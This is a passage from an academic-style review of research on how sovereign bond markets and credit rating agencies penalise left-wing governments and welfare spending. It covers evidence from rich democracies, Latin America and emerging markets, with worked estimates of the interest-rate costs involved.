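In the 1980s, replacing a British Conservative government with a Labour one would have moved the cabinet from 0.23 to 0.73 on this scale. Kwon and Pontusson's equation links a shift of that size to an increase in social spending of 0.56% of GDP in the first year, although they describe this as the lasting increase. About 85% of each year's change carries over into the next, so the total increase after four years would be about 1.8% of GDP. That is a substantial difference between parties in a decade when Britain, France and Italy were removing or had already removed their exchange controls.

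To explain the rise and fall, Kwon and Pontusson allowed the party effect to depend on globalisation, measured on an index from 0 to 1. They estimated the effect separately for countries where union membership held up between 1980 and 2002 (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden) and for 11 countries where it fell. In Sweden the share of workers in unions stayed at 78%, while in Britain it dropped from 52% to 30%. The table shows what their coefficients imply for a change of government as large as the British one.

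| Globalisation index | Extra social spending in the first year, stable unions (% of GDP) | Extra social spending in the first year, declining unions (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| 0.9 | +0.95 | −0.28 |

More globalisation went with a wider gap between the policies of left-wing and right-wing governments where unions stayed strong, as Garrett's argument predicts, but the gap closed where unions shrank. If mobile capital alone determined policy, open markets could hardly have had these opposite effects.

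These results are fragile, however. Neither interaction would pass the usual 5% significance test, and the stable group consists of four Nordic countries and Belgium, which are alike in more ways than their unions. The effect is also weaker in an index of how generous unemployment, sickness and pension benefits are, where it was reliable in only one of 23 windows. Perhaps the parties differed more over public services, which that index leaves out. The gap may also have vanished because right-wing parties moved towards the welfare state, rather than because the left gave in, and the data can't be used to determine which happened.

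### Left-wing austerity in crises

Governments depend most on investors in a slump, when revenue falls and they need to borrow more. In *Left-wing austerity during international crises*, Raess argues that heavily indebted left-wing governments were stricter with their budgets than right-wing ones in the two big crises after 1990. They were less likely to stimulate the economy during the long recession of the early 1990s. They also increased spending less in 2008 and 2009, and cut it more in 2011 and 2012. The early 1980s crisis followed an older pattern, in which left-wing governments did less than right-wing ones to reduce their deficits during the recovery of 1984. Raess attributes this to low debt and less open capital markets.

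Raess calls the cause a "credibility gap". Investors suspect the left of borrowing too much, defaulting or letting inflation shrink its debts, so an indebted left-wing government has to show more restraint to borrow at the same rates as a right-wing one. Investors' suspicion would then shape policy even though a simple comparison of yields would show no difference.

This evidence comes from what governments did, and pressures other than financial markets could have led them to the same policies. European fiscal rules tightened during the euro crisis. Voters may also accept cuts more readily from a party they trust to protect the welfare state. However, Raess excludes five countries under international bailouts from the averages for 2011 and 2012, which removes the clearest cases of lenders dictating terms.

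Bond yields are one way to test for the credibility gap. If left-wing governments must run smaller deficits than right-wing ones to borrow at the same rate, a left-wing government should pay a higher rate than a right-wing one with the same debt and deficit.

### What a left-wing cabinet pays

In *Room to Move*, Mosley estimates that governments with an all-left cabinet pay about 0.2 percentage points more in interest than those with an all-right cabinet. Only one of the 38 fund managers interviewed called the governing party important, yet by Mosley's estimates a left-wing cabinet adds as much to the interest rate as a deficit larger by 4% of GDP. A recent American estimate is that each additional 1% of GDP in the deficit adds 0.16 points. At that rate, a left-wing government would need a deficit only about 1.25% of GDP smaller to cancel the premium.

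The premium costs a government little. With debt of 100% of GDP that falls due evenly over sixteen years, a government refinances a quarter of it in a four-year term. By the end of the term, the extra 0.2 points would cost 0.05% of GDP a year. Kwon and Pontusson's estimate for the 1980s implies that social spending would rise by more than thirty times that amount over the same period. A party that wanted such an increase would have little reason to give it up over a premium this small, though it might worry about a larger one in a crisis.

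*Sovereign Spreads and the Political Leaning of Nations* (Cotoc, Johri and Sosa-Padilla, 2021) reports much larger figures. It compares the average spreads of 56 countries from 1975 to 2020 with the share of years each had a left-wing government, which was 87% in Ecuador and 20% in Turkey. A country always governed by the left pays 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points more than one never governed by it. NBER's *Bond Markets Pay Attention to Countries’ Political Leanings* expresses this result as spreads 0.8 to 1.15 percentage points higher for a 50% higher propensity to elect the left. The version of the paper published in 2025 also reports higher and more volatile spreads for countries that elect the left more often.

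These estimates are roughly ten times Mosley's, partly because the 56 countries include many that investors think might default. The typical spread is 3.2 percentage points, far above what most rich democracies pay. For a country with the average external debt of 41% of GDP, the estimated gap would eventually cost between 0.7% and 1% of GDP a year.

Cotoc and colleagues averaged each country's data over the whole period. With only one observation per country, their regression can't show whether, for example, Ecuador's spread rises when the left takes office. Something else, such as a history of inequality or dependence on oil, could make a country both more inclined to vote left and riskier to lend to. Adjusting for debt, the budget balance, the exchange rate regime, past default crises and the volatility of GDP reduces the estimate from 2.4 points to 1.6, which is no longer statistically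 significant at the 5% level. Without these adjustments, the share of years under the left accounts for only about 4% of the variation in spreads between countries.

The database also uses broad political labels, counting communist, socialist and social democratic parties as left-wing, and conservative and Christian democratic ones as right-wing. An average for left-wing governments could therefore reflect investors' fear of a few radical ones more than any dislike of social democrats.

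### Whether lenders charge for the party or for its expected spending

Cotoc and colleagues also built a model to explain why lenders might charge these countries more. In the model, a government borrows abroad and decides each year whether to repay. If it defaults, it keeps the money it owed, but national income falls and lenders shut it out of the bond market for six and a half years on average. In a slump, it can cut spending and repay, or default and spend more.

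Both parties have the same tastes and want to hold on to power. They differ in how voters respond to their spending. From data on governments' popularity and on election results, the researchers estimated:

popular support (right) = 0.483 + 0.481 × government spending as a share of GDP

popular support (left) = 0.483 + 0.724 × government spending as a share of GDP

chance of re-election = A × popular support^ω

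The exponent ω is 0.95 for the left and 0.72 for the right. Election efficiency, A, measures how readily a country's political system turns popularity into victory, and averages 1.07. With these values, cutting spending from 15% to 10% of GDP lowers a left-wing government's chance of re-election by 3.8 percentage points and a right-wing government's by 2.2. Because the left has slightly more to lose from austerity, it defaults a little sooner as income falls, and lenders anticipate this by charging it higher interest rates.

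The researchers then compared two imaginary countries that differ only in A. The left governs 54% of the time in the first country, where A is 1.18, and 48% of the time in the second, where A is 0.88. At the same level of debt, the first country's spread is about two percentage points higher.

Which party governs can explain little of that gap. In the researchers' regression on real countries, six more years in a hundred under the left would be associated with a spread only 0.10 to 0.14 points higher. The gap in the model arises mainly because a higher A makes austerity more damaging for both parties, so a right-wing government in the first country is also quicker to default than one in the second. Lenders in the model set interest rates according to what they expect any government of that country to do in a bad year. The same electoral system also largely explains why the left wins often.

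A stronger preference for public spending doesn't produce the premium either. In one variant, Cotoc and colleagues made the left value public services more and fixed each party's chance of re-election regardless of how much it spent. When they raised the left's chance, it governed more often, but the average spread fell by about a quarter. A government that expects to stay in office has more reason to protect its access to credit. In this model, lenders accept a party that likes to spend as long as it will cut spending when it has to.

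The direct evidence for this mechanism is thin. Spreads are higher in countries with a higher estimated A, but this result covers only 23 countries and is not significant at the 5% level. The evidence is stronger for a second prediction, that government spending follows the ups and downs of the economy more closely where the left governs more often. This pattern holds across the 56 countries. Raess found roughly the same in rich democracies after 1990, where the left may want to protect spending in a slump but expensive credit makes that harder.

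### Power-sharing and polarised parties

If lenders set yields by what they expect a government to do, they should also care how easily the next government could undo it. Breen and McMenamin (2011), in *Political Institutions, Credible Commitment, and Sovereign Debt in Advanced Economies*, start from this problem. A government may promise to reduce its deficit, get a lower yield, and then spend the savings. Or it may keep its promise but lose an election to a party that never made one. Investors foresee both possibilities, so they ask for a higher yield from the start. A right-wing government can break its promise as easily as a left-wing one, by cutting taxes. The British government whose announcement set off the 2022 bond market fall was Conservative and planned large tax cuts.

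Breen and McMenamin argue that promises are more believable where parties share power and less believable where the main parties are far apart. Coalitions, they reason, find it hard to change course, and some of their members often survive an election. They tested this with yields in 23 rich countries from 1970 to 2009. Their index of power concentration draws on the number of parties in parliament, how far parties share cabinets, how closely seats match votes and how interest groups are organised. They measured polarisation by the distance between the two largest parties' manifestos.

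An increase of one standard deviation in concentration raises the yield by about 0.7 percentage points. For polarisation, Breen and McMenamin report 0.65 points, although their estimate from all 23 countries implies less than 0.5. The two effects reinforce each other, so yields are highest where one party governs alone and its main rival wants very different policies.

The government's own ideology, by contrast, has no reliable effect on average. It seems to matter only where power is concentrated:

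change in yield from a one-unit move to the right = 0.31 − 0.49 × concentration of power.

In a country where power is one standard deviation more concentrated than average, a typical move to the right lowers the yield by about 0.24 points, close to Mosley's figure for a complete change of cabinet. In a country with average concentration, the formula gives a small increase that could easily be due to chance. This difference makes sense if investors care about what a party can do in office, since a left-wing party in a four-party coalition may have the same programme as one that governs alone but far less chance of carrying it out.

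Breen and McMenamin also tried the database of party labels that Cotoc and colleagues later used. The table compares these results with the other estimates. An asterisk marks figures that are not reliably different from zero.

| Study | Comparison | Countries | Extra yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosley | All-left or all-right cabinet | 15 rich democracies | 0.2 |
| Breen and McMenamin | Left-wing government or another | 23 rich countries | −0.09* |
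| Breen and McMenamin | Change to a left-wing government | 23 rich countries | 0.34* |
| Cotoc and colleagues | Always or never governed by the left | 56 countries, rich and poor | 1.6–2.4 |

The second row doesn't refute Mosley, because its margin of error of nearly 0.9 points either way is too wide to detect a true premium of 0.2 points. But a lasting premium of two points for every left-wing government in a rich country would have shown up. The large estimate from the 56 countries therefore probably reflects poorer borrowers, lasting differences between countries, or both.

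The findings on power-sharing also have a weakness. Breen and McMenamin's models, unlike Peppel-Srebrny's, don't give each year its own baseline, so any feature of politics that changed steadily could appear to have caused the worldwide fall in yields. When they used the gap between each country's yield and the American one, which removes much of the movement that countries share, concentration alone no longer had a reliable effect. Concentration combined with polarisation still did, and that part of the argument is the most convincing.

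### Elections, reforms and volatile spreads

Leal (2026), in *New evidence on the macroeconomic, fiscal and political drivers*, extends the euro-area evidence to the end of 2024, using quarterly spreads over German yields in 15 member countries. The main influences on spreads are debt, the budget balance before interest, inflation and stress in money markets. Elections raise spreads only in highly indebted countries. That fits the argument about credible promises, since a new government that changes course can do more damage where debt is already high. It also suggests that investors may demand higher yields because an election's result is uncertain, whichever side wins.

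Leal also finds lower spreads where governments adopt liberalising reforms, which left-wing governments are usually less keen on. A left-wing government could therefore pay more to borrow because it declines to make these reforms, even if investors ignored its party label. This suggests a somewhat broader constraint than Mosley described, although investors may value the reforms mainly for the growth and revenue they expect to follow.

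The kind of left-wing party probably matters too. Leal cites Shülts and Pape (2024), who found that investors demand higher returns where populist parties are strong, and that left-wing populism has the larger effect. Mosley's data end in 1995 and contain few left-wing populist governments, so the estimate of 0.2 points may be a poor guide to what investors would charge them.

Brooks, Cunha and Mosley (2019), in *Elections, Ideology and Experience?*, argue that left-wing victories in developing countries have no systematic effect on government borrowing costs, because investors can infer little from a party's ideology about what it will do. They regard the sell-offs that sometimes follow such victories as exceptions. Later work by the same researchers, reviewed by Leal, finds that these victories do make spreads more volatile, particularly when a new government takes office. The swings may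 cancel out over several years, but a government that has to refinance a large bond in its first months must pay the rate investors demand at the time.

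## How credit ratings bring welfare and party politics into bond prices

Fund managers who never read about a country's welfare programmes may still react to them by relying on its sovereign rating, a rating agency's grade of how likely the government is to repay its debts. If agencies give lower grades to governments with generous benefits, and investors buy and sell by grade, welfare policy will affect yields even though most managers could truthfully say they ignore it.

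For rich democracies, this is probably the most serious challenge to Mosley's conclusion, because interviews with fund managers would miss it. Her own reasoning suggests it, since a manager who finds it too expensive to study 20 countries in detail has a good reason to use a grade that sums up each one.

### What the agencies assess

Three companies, Standard and Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, produce nearly all the sovereign ratings that investors use. In 2024, S&P rated 137 governments, Moody's 142 and Fitch 117 (Ballard-Rosa, Loeffler and colleagues, *Sovereign Credit Ratings, Economic Information and Executive Approval*, 2026). Many governments pay for their own ratings. The best grade from S&P and Fitch is AAA, followed by AA+, AA, AA− and so on, and each step is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are investment grade, and the rest are speculative, or junk.

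*Entitlements in the crosshairs* (Barta and Johnston 2019), the conference version of a 2021 article, examines the rating agencies' published methods. The methods hardly mention particular welfare programmes, but all three agencies stress "fiscal flexibility", a government's ability to cut spending soon after a shock, even if doing so hurts it politically. Under S&P's 2011 method, analysts judged this partly from public wages, pensions and health care, and from whether the government had made cuts in the past when it needed to.

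An invented example shows why this might lower the rating of a country whose finances are currently sound. Suppose two governments each have a deficit of 2% of GDP. One spends heavily on services that ministers can trim, and the other on unemployment benefits that the law guarantees. In a recession, the first government's deficit rises to 4% and the second's to 7%. An agency that had rated both AA+ might have to cut the second's rating by several notches at once. Barta and Johnston call this a rating failure, which costs investors money and damages the agency's reputation.

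The agency could avoid a sudden cut by adjusting its grades whenever new data arrive, but investors dislike frequent changes because each one can force them to trade. So the agency gives the second government a lower grade from the start and leaves it there. Barta and Johnston describe this as insurance for the agency. S&P's 2010 criteria support their reading, since analysts had to consider how a borrower would cope with a moderately severe recession, even if they thought one unlikely.

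### How much of a rating is judgement

Analysts have to judge a country's politics, because no formula determines how hard a coalition would find it to cut pensions. In *The politics of creditworthiness*, Barta and Makszin (2021) studied 635 reports that S&P issued between 1999 and 2012 to justify its ratings of 40 European countries. They measured how often terms related to politics, policy, the economy and the budget appeared.

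Politics and policy made up over a third of the substantive content of S&P's rating reports. S&P examined policy, including welfare reform and privatisation as well as borrowing, about equally closely in rich and poorer countries. Until the global financial crisis, it paid less attention to elections, scandals and disputes within governments in developed countries and those about to join the EU than elsewhere. Barta and Makszin's summary of this work, *The strings of the ‘golden straightjacket’* (Cambridge University Press), contrasts their results with Moody's statement that it is "agnostic" about how governments balance their budgets.

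The word counts show what analysts wrote about, which may differ from what affected the rating. An analyst who discusses a pension reform only because it will reduce the deficit adds to the policy count but could still be agnostic in Moody's sense. Johnston and Barta (2017), in *Arbiters or Meddlers*, went further by combining more than 600 of S&P's reports with party manifestos and economic data. After controlling for economic and budget figures, they found that S&P gave lower ratings to left-wing governments and to governments that maintained welfare commitments. S&P was also more likely to question a government's forecasts and promises when the left was in power.

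Ballard-Rosa and colleagues cite research that found American agencies give better ratings to countries that are strategically close to the United States. They add that the better ratings may be rational, because Washington or the International Monetary Fund is more likely to rescue such countries.

### How a grade reaches the yield

Large investors can afford their own analysts, so they may not need a rating agency to tell them that Italy has a lot of debt. Phenomenal World's *Rating Sovereigns* (2022) argues that ratings matter because contracts and regulations refer to them. A pension fund wants to limit the risks its manager takes without checking every bond, so their contract might allow only bonds rated AA− or better. If an agency then cuts a country from AA− to A+, the manager has to sell that country's bonds, even if he or she considers them safe.

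Bank rules work in a similar way. The revised international standards divide rated governments into five groups, three of them investment grade, and a government's group helps determine how much risk a bank must assign to its bonds. Financial firms also use ratings to agree on which bonds they will accept as security for short-term loans to one another. A downgrade can therefore reduce demand for a bond at several kinds of institution at once, even if none of them has changed its opinion of the government.

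After the financial crisis, American lawmakers tried to remove ratings from public regulation, and European authorities tightened supervision of the rating agencies. Neither did much to reduce the agencies' influence. Phenomenal World attributes this to the need for a common measure of risk and the lack of a better one.

Forced selling is most dangerous in a panic. Ireland's bank rescues added almost 100% of GDP to public debt, and in two years its rating fell ten notches, from AAA to junk at Moody's. The rating later settled at A+. The debt justified some of the fall, but Phenomenal World attributes much of it to panic. When investors panic and stop lending, they can cause a default by a government that could otherwise have paid. The agencies therefore lower their ratings during a panic, which forces more investors to sell.

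### What welfare spending does to a rating

Barta and Johnston tested whether agencies mark down welfare states, using ratings of 23 rich countries from 1995 to 2014. They turned the grades into numbers from 1 (CCC+ or below) to 17 (AAA). Many rich countries are rated AAA even though some are safer than others, so they used Tobit regression, which accounts for the scale's upper limit.

Like Peppel-Srebrny's model, theirs gives each country and each year its own baseline. It also holds fixed the budget balance, growth, inflation, unemployment, the trade balance, the governing party and recent rating changes, so a larger current deficit alone does not explain the result for benefits. The table shows the change in rating, in notches, when spending on benefits such as pensions, sick pay and unemployment insurance rises by 1% of GDP. An asterisk marks estimates that are not reliably different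 from zero.

| Version of the model | S&P | Moody's | Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.51 |
| With debt in place of the budget balance | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.28 |
| With a standard regression instead of Tobit | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| Years before the European debt crisis, 1995–2008 | −0.11* | −0.13* | −0.36 |

In the main model, raising benefit spending by one standard deviation (about 3.6% of GDP) lowers the rating by between 1.4 notches at S&P and 2 at Moody's. Some of these effects are less than half as large in the other versions of the model, and without the crisis years only Fitch's penalty is reliable. During the crisis, output fell and more people claimed benefits, so benefit spending rose as a share of GDP just as the agencies were downgrading governments. The controls for growth and unemployment may not fully account for this.

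Barta and Johnston also measured how generous the benefit rules were, because that doesn't change automatically in a recession. More generous unemployment insurance was associated with lower ratings at all three agencies, and this held in every version of the model for S&P and Fitch. More generous pensions were reliably associated with lower ratings only at Fitch.

The agencies did not penalise the welfare state as a whole. Higher spending on public employees was associated with better ratings from S&P but not from Moody's or Fitch. Spending on services such as health care, education and housing had no effect on S&P's ratings, a positive effect on Moody's and a weakly negative effect on Fitch's. If the agencies had been hostile to big government in general, the pattern would have been more uniform.

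### What the governing party does to a rating

In a 2018 article, Barta and Johnston reported that agencies give lower ratings to centre-left governments in rich countries. Their later models also compare governments by the prime minister's party. Governments led by social democrats receive lower ratings than those led by conservatives or liberals, but always by less than one notch. This result is reliable in at least six of the eight models for each agency. The penalty is larger for Christian democrats, a centre-right family of parties, and exceeds one notch in some models.

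Rating analysts seem to use the governing party as a clue to what a government will protect in a crisis. If agencies simply disliked the left, Christian democrats should get better ratings than social democrats. Barta and Johnston point out that Christian democratic parties have traditionally supported generous social insurance, and led the governments with the most generous schemes in their data.

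Barta and Johnston (2023), in *Rating Politics*, added interviews with sovereign rating analysts to the statistics and the published methods. They argue that agencies expect some centre-left policies to leave a government more exposed to shocks, so they lower the rating in advance, whether or not the government ever adopts those policies. According to Best (2024), in *The Fear of Failure*, the surprising conclusion of *Rating Politics* is that these powerful agencies act mainly out of fear of getting it wrong.

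### From notches to percentage points

Barta and Johnston estimate that a one-notch drop raises a government's spread over American bonds by 57 to 94 basis points. The effect of a policy on the yield is then

extra yield = notches lost × extra yield per notch.

The tax-funded pension plan from the first section costs 2% of GDP and leaves the deficit unchanged. In the main model, ratings fall by an average of 0.48 notches across the three agencies for each 1% of GDP, so the plan would lower the government's rating by about one notch and raise its bond yield by 0.56 to 0.91 percentage points.

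That effect is very large compared with the earlier estimates. In Mosley's regression, inflation would have to be 2.4 to 4 points higher, or the deficit larger by 11% to 18% of GDP, to raise the yield as much. Under the recent American estimate of 0.16 points, the deficit would still have to be larger by 3.5% to 5.7% of GDP. For a government with debt of 100% of GDP, the extra interest would eventually equal a quarter to a half of the cost of the pensions.

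The standard regression gives an increase of 0.22 to 0.36 points. Even this increase is close to the 0.32 points that the American estimate implies for a government that borrows 2% of GDP instead of taxing.

Credit ratings respond slowly to higher benefit spending. When Barta and Johnston separated immediate from long-run effects, they found that an extra 1.6% of GDP in benefits eventually lowered a country's rating by one notch at Fitch, as did 2.2% at Moody's and 2.35% at S&P. For an immediate one-notch downgrade, a country would have to raise benefits in a single year by nearly 10% of GDP at Moody's and by over 15% at Fitch. A downgrade then raises interest costs gradually, as the government refinances its debt, so later governments would pay much of the extra interest resulting from a new benefit.

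This calculation probably also overstates the cost of a notch. The 57 to 94 basis points come from years that include the euro crisis, when ratings and bond prices fell together in countries such as Ireland. If rising spreads caused some of the downgrades, the estimate attributes to ratings an increase in spreads that investors partly caused themselves. Barta and Johnston acknowledge that they had no good way to separate the effect of ratings on spreads from the effect of spreads on ratings.

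The estimate is also an average over very different notches. A government's bonds remain acceptable to most investors after losing AAA, but a fall from BBB− to BB+ can exclude them from many portfolios. When S&P took away the United States' AAA rating in August 2011, American yields fell because frightened investors still regarded the bonds as the safest thing to buy. The case is exceptional, and Barta and Johnston's spread estimates exclude the United States, but it shows that losing a notch does not have a fixed effect on yields.

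The biggest difficulty is that a penalty this large should also appear in regressions of yields on spending that don't hold ratings fixed, because those include every way spending affects yields. Mosley found no reliable effect for transfers, and Peppel-Srebrny's estimates put the penalty for the same pension plan at between zero and 0.19 points. Peppel-Srebrny's measure combines benefits with public wages, which S&P seems to reward, so it may understate the penalty, but it is unlikely to miss most of a penalty of 0.56 points or more. The effect through ratings is probably real but nearer the bottom of the range than the top, and perhaps below the range.

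Mosley's premium of 0.2 points for an all-left cabinet is easier to reconcile with the ratings. It would correspond to between a fifth and a third of a notch, well within the one-notch limit that Barta and Johnston report for social democrats.

### Whether ratings lead or follow the market

If agencies only repeat what investors already think, ratings can't cause a penalty on welfare. Ballard-Rosa and colleagues review several studies suggesting that investors have usually adjusted prices before an agency acts. One of these, by González-Rozada and Levy Yeyati, found that ratings mostly reflected changes in spreads. Binici and Hutchison (2018), in *Do credit rating agencies provide valuable information*, give two reasons why a downgrade might have little effect. The price already contains most of the information if the agency uses the same economic data as investors, and agencies often announce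 beforehand that they are reviewing a rating.

Other studies in the same review suggest otherwise. Cantor and Packer found in 1996 that ratings were linked to spreads even after accounting for economic data and a country's history of default. Brooks, Cunha and Mosley found that whether a country is rated investment grade or junk predicts what it pays to borrow, even allowing for national and global conditions.

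Barta and Johnston tested whether the penalty for benefits starts with the rating agencies or with investors. When they held spreads fixed, benefits still lowered ratings, so the agencies were not merely following the market. When they held ratings fixed, benefits no longer affected spreads. They conclude that the penalty starts with the agencies and that investors themselves are indifferent to benefits.

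The first result is fairly convincing. The second is weaker evidence, because it would also arise if investors themselves disliked generous benefits and the rating happened to summarize their opinion well. Holding the rating fixed would then remove the investors' reaction along with the agency's. However, one detail suggests that investors and agencies think differently. S&P gave better ratings where public pay was higher, but higher public pay raised spreads when ratings were held fixed.

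Studies of what happens around a downgrade also miss part of the influence that Barta and Johnston have in mind. A country that has been rated AA for 15 years because of its pension system may never have a surprise downgrade, but if investment rules favour AAA bonds, it can still pay slightly more to borrow in each of those years than an otherwise identical AAA country.

### Benefits as a guide to future deficits

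An agency that marks down generous benefits may simply be forecasting larger deficits. Unemployment insurance, the programme that agencies penalise most consistently, automatically costs more in a slump. The weaker results for pensions fit this explanation, because pensions are hard to cut but spending on them doesn't jump in a recession. If it is right, the 0.56 to 0.91 points may overstate the cost of the pension plan, because the calculation treats all benefits alike.

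The penalty would then still depend on one of the numbers on the fund managers' list. A government could reduce it without making benefits less generous on average, for example by building up a reserve in good years or by agreeing in advance how contributions will rise in bad ones. Such measures would not reduce a penalty based on ideology.

Barta and Johnston argue that the agencies lower ratings by more than a country's creditworthiness warrants, to protect themselves from embarrassment. They note that S&P itself described deterioration on the scale it guards against as relatively uncommon. But bond buyers also worry mainly about uncommon events. To show that the penalty is excessive, researchers would need evidence that governments with large benefit systems coped better with shocks than their ratings implied. Barta and Johnston don't test this, and defaults by rich countries are too rare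 to settle the question.

*Rating Politics* (Barta 2024), a summary of the book's argument, adds that the penalties may be self-defeating. If they push governments into choices that harm growth and social stability, they could eventually weaken governments' ability to repay, which ratings are supposed to measure.

### From the rating to government policy

A lower rating might raise a government's borrowing costs without changing its policies. In *Credit Rating Agencies and the IPE*, Soudis (2015) examined the great majority of rated countries and found a clear trend towards deregulation and market-friendly reform. But countries with low ratings or frequent downgrades did not reform differently from highly rated ones. This held for labour, credit and business regulation, inflation, property rights and the size of the public sector. Soudis concludes that the agencies have played a limited role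 in prompting reform.

This is evidence about how governments respond, so it doesn't contradict Barta and Johnston's findings on ratings and yields. The comparison would also miss pressure that leads highly rated governments to reform to keep their ratings and poorly rated ones to reform to improve theirs, because the two groups would look the same. Still, if downgrades regularly forced governments to shrink the public sector, some difference should have appeared.

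Ratings can also affect policy through voters, whether or not yields change. In a 2026 paper, Mosley, Ballard-Rosa, Loeffler and Rosendorff argue that people who find it hard to judge their leaders' economic competence use ratings as an outside opinion that takes little effort to get. Few people look up a rating, but opposition politicians tell them about it. In Nigeria, for instance, the presidential candidate Peter Obi called a 2023 downgrade "a wake-up call".

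The researchers measured the effect using Gallup opinion polls that were in progress in 33 countries when an agency changed the country's rating. They compared people interviewed in the few days before the announcement with those interviewed in the few days after. After a downgrade, approval of the leader fell by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to countries that received upgrades. Among people in downgraded countries alone, the fall was 3 to 4 points after adjusting for age, sex, education and urban residence. Upgrades had no reliable effect in these polls.

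In quarterly data from 60 countries, a downgrade was also associated with a 6.6-point fall in net approval (approval minus disapproval). A fall of that size would result if about 3.3% of people switched from approval to disapproval. Other research suggests that such losses can affect elections. According to the World Bank paper *Credit Ratings and Fiscal Responsibility*, governments that entered an election year just after a downgrade were 27 percentage points more likely to lose.

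The effect is probably weaker in the rich democracies that Mosley first studied. In the polls, it was concentrated among less educated people and in places where the exchange rate had been volatile, and it was undetectable where the currency was stable. In the quarterly data, it was largest where governments published little economic information. But *The Impact of Sovereign Credit Ratings on Voters’ Preferences* (Nguyen, Alsakka and Mantovan, 2023) found that downgrades also reduced support for governments in the EU between 2000 and 2017.

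A government that expands benefits may gain more voters by doing so than it loses from a downgrade. Politicians who already want to cut spending can use the rating to make their case. George Osborne, Britain's finance minister from 2010, repeatedly cited the need to keep the country's AAA rating as a reason for his austerity budgets.

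## Where the constraint is broader: poorer borrowers, foreign lenders and crises

Most of the governments discussed so far run rich democracies, and most of their lenders expected repayment. Mosley's explanation of the narrow constraint depends on that expectation. By the same reasoning, investors who think a government might default should also study its politics, its labour rules and how it spends its money. Mosley found that they do this in developing countries. Later work on Latin America supports her but also shows that the pressure rises and falls with commodity prices and American interest rates, which the borrowing government can't control.

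### Why default risk makes more policies matter

For a one-year bond that might default, the yield that matches a safe bond's average return satisfies

(1 + yield) × (1 − chance of default × share lost) = 1 + safe return.

Suppose safe bonds return 4%, a default would cost investors half of what they are owed, and a new labour law doubles the chance of default. The table shows how the law changes the yield in two invented countries.

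| Chance of default | Yield before the law | Yield after the law | Extra yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, rising to 0.2% | 4.05% | 4.10% | 0.05 |
| 5%, rising to 10% | 6.67% | 9.47% | 2.81 |

A fund with $50 million in each country loses about $25,000 in the first and $1.3 million in the second. Only the larger loss might justify hiring an analyst. So although the cost of information leads investors to ignore labour law in rich democracies, it gives them no reason to ignore it in a country that might default.

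Courts have little power to make a government pay its debts, so investors have to judge whether it will be willing to pay as well as whether it can. According to Campello's *Entre o capital e o voto* (2018), they judge ability to pay by how the government allocates spending and how its tax system works, and willingness by election results, party ideology and the officials who run economic policy.

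A default scare in one country can also make investors study others more closely. Cole, Neuhann and Ordoñez, in *Information Spillovers and Sovereign Debt*, model bond auctions in which each successful bidder pays the price it bid. Uninformed bidders tend to win many bonds when better-informed rivals have learned bad news and stayed away, and few when the news is good. So once some investors start doing research, the others have more reason to do it too. In the model, a shock in one country can prompt investors across the market to do research, which makes yields jump in risky countries and fall in safe ones.

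### What investors watch in poorer countries

*Financial Market–Government Relations in Emerging Markets* (Mosley 2003) concludes that investors' influence is strong and broad in developing countries that let capital move freely. It quotes an investor who said of developing countries that "who governs matters in these markets", whereas only one of the 38 managers in *Room to Move* called who governs important in rich democracies. *Manias, panics and crashes in emerging markets* (Naqvi 2018) cites Mosley's book for evidence that investors in developing countries care about the components of public spending, the sources of government revenue and even the structure of the pension system.

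Mosley's evidence on emerging markets comes from follow-up interviews, credit ratings and what she calls, in *Governments and the Markets*, "simple statistical analysis". She found that the breadth of the constraint varied between these markets. Her evidence is thinner here than for rich democracies, but other researchers have since found investors reacting to politics and default risk in ways that fit her conclusion.

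Argentina's presidential primary of August 2019 was an unusually clean test of whether investors care who governs. Polls had put Alberto Fernández 7.2 percentage points ahead of the sitting president, but he won by 15.6. Ocampo and Cachanosky (2025), in *Regime uncertainty and exchange rate dynamics*, class Fernández as a populist and treat the surprise as a natural experiment. The peso fell sharply at once, before any policy had changed. Because polls already favoured Fernández, the fall probably understates investors' concern. That concern may still have been mainly about future inflation and deficits.

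Investors who lend to the governments of poorer countries also react to who else has lent to them. Liu and Mosley (2025), in *Sovereign Risk, Creditor Heterogeneity and Chinese Capital*, studied announcements of Chinese loans between 2007 and 2022 and found that they raised borrowing costs, especially when the loan was meant to support the budget or provide emergency cash. A government that needs such a loan may already be in trouble, so the news could worry investors even if they have no objection to China as a lender.

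Governments risk losing lenders as well as paying them more. Converse and Mallucci, in *Differential Treatment in the Bond Market*, matched default probabilities for 27 developed and emerging markets with the monthly holdings of individual bond funds. Funds reduced their holdings when default risk rose, and the same rise led to the largest cuts in countries with high debt or high risk.

### Left-wing presidents in booms and busts

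Brazil's election of October 2002 shows how strong this pressure can be. In the six months before the vote, investors came to expect that Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the left-wing Workers' Party would win. By Campello's account, share prices fell by more than half, the currency lost 40% and the country's risk premium doubled. Spreads on Brazil's government bonds passed 20 percentage points. A government refinancing dollar debt worth 10% of GDP at an extra 20 points would pay another 2% of GDP a year in interest.

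Lula won, then adopted an orthodox economic programme and put conservatives in charge of the central bank and the finance ministry. A member of his team described this as "giving up the rings to keep the fingers" (quoted in Campello 2015, *Currency Crisis, Policy Switch, and Ideological Convergence in Brazil*).

Fear of Lula may not explain the whole crisis, because neighbouring Argentina had defaulted at the end of 2001. Miller, Thampanishvong and Zhang (2003), in *Learning to Forget?*, examined whether Brazil's spreads were due to contagion from Argentina, domestic politics or both. They showed that contagion could in principle set off a self-fulfilling crisis, in which investors who fear a default demand such high interest that the government is better off defaulting.

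In *The Politics of Market Discipline in Latin America*, Campello (2015) examined bond spreads during 39 presidencies in nine countries to see whether Brazil was typical. She combined commodity prices and international interest rates into an index of good economic times. Investors generally saw presidents who favoured a large economic role for the state as riskier than right-wing presidents or market-friendly moderates on the left. In good times, they no longer distinguished between the right and the moderate left, but they still charged more to lend to the radical left.

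This may help explain why Brooks, Cunha and Mosley found in 2019 that left-wing victories in developing countries have no systematic effect on borrowing costs. If investors penalise moderate left-wing governments only in bad times, the average effect over good and bad years can be close to zero.

Campello then compared winning candidates' promises with what they did in office, using 89 elections in 15 countries. Left-wing presidents were more likely to abandon their programmes if they took office during a currency crisis. They mostly kept to their programmes during booms and even during ordinary growth.

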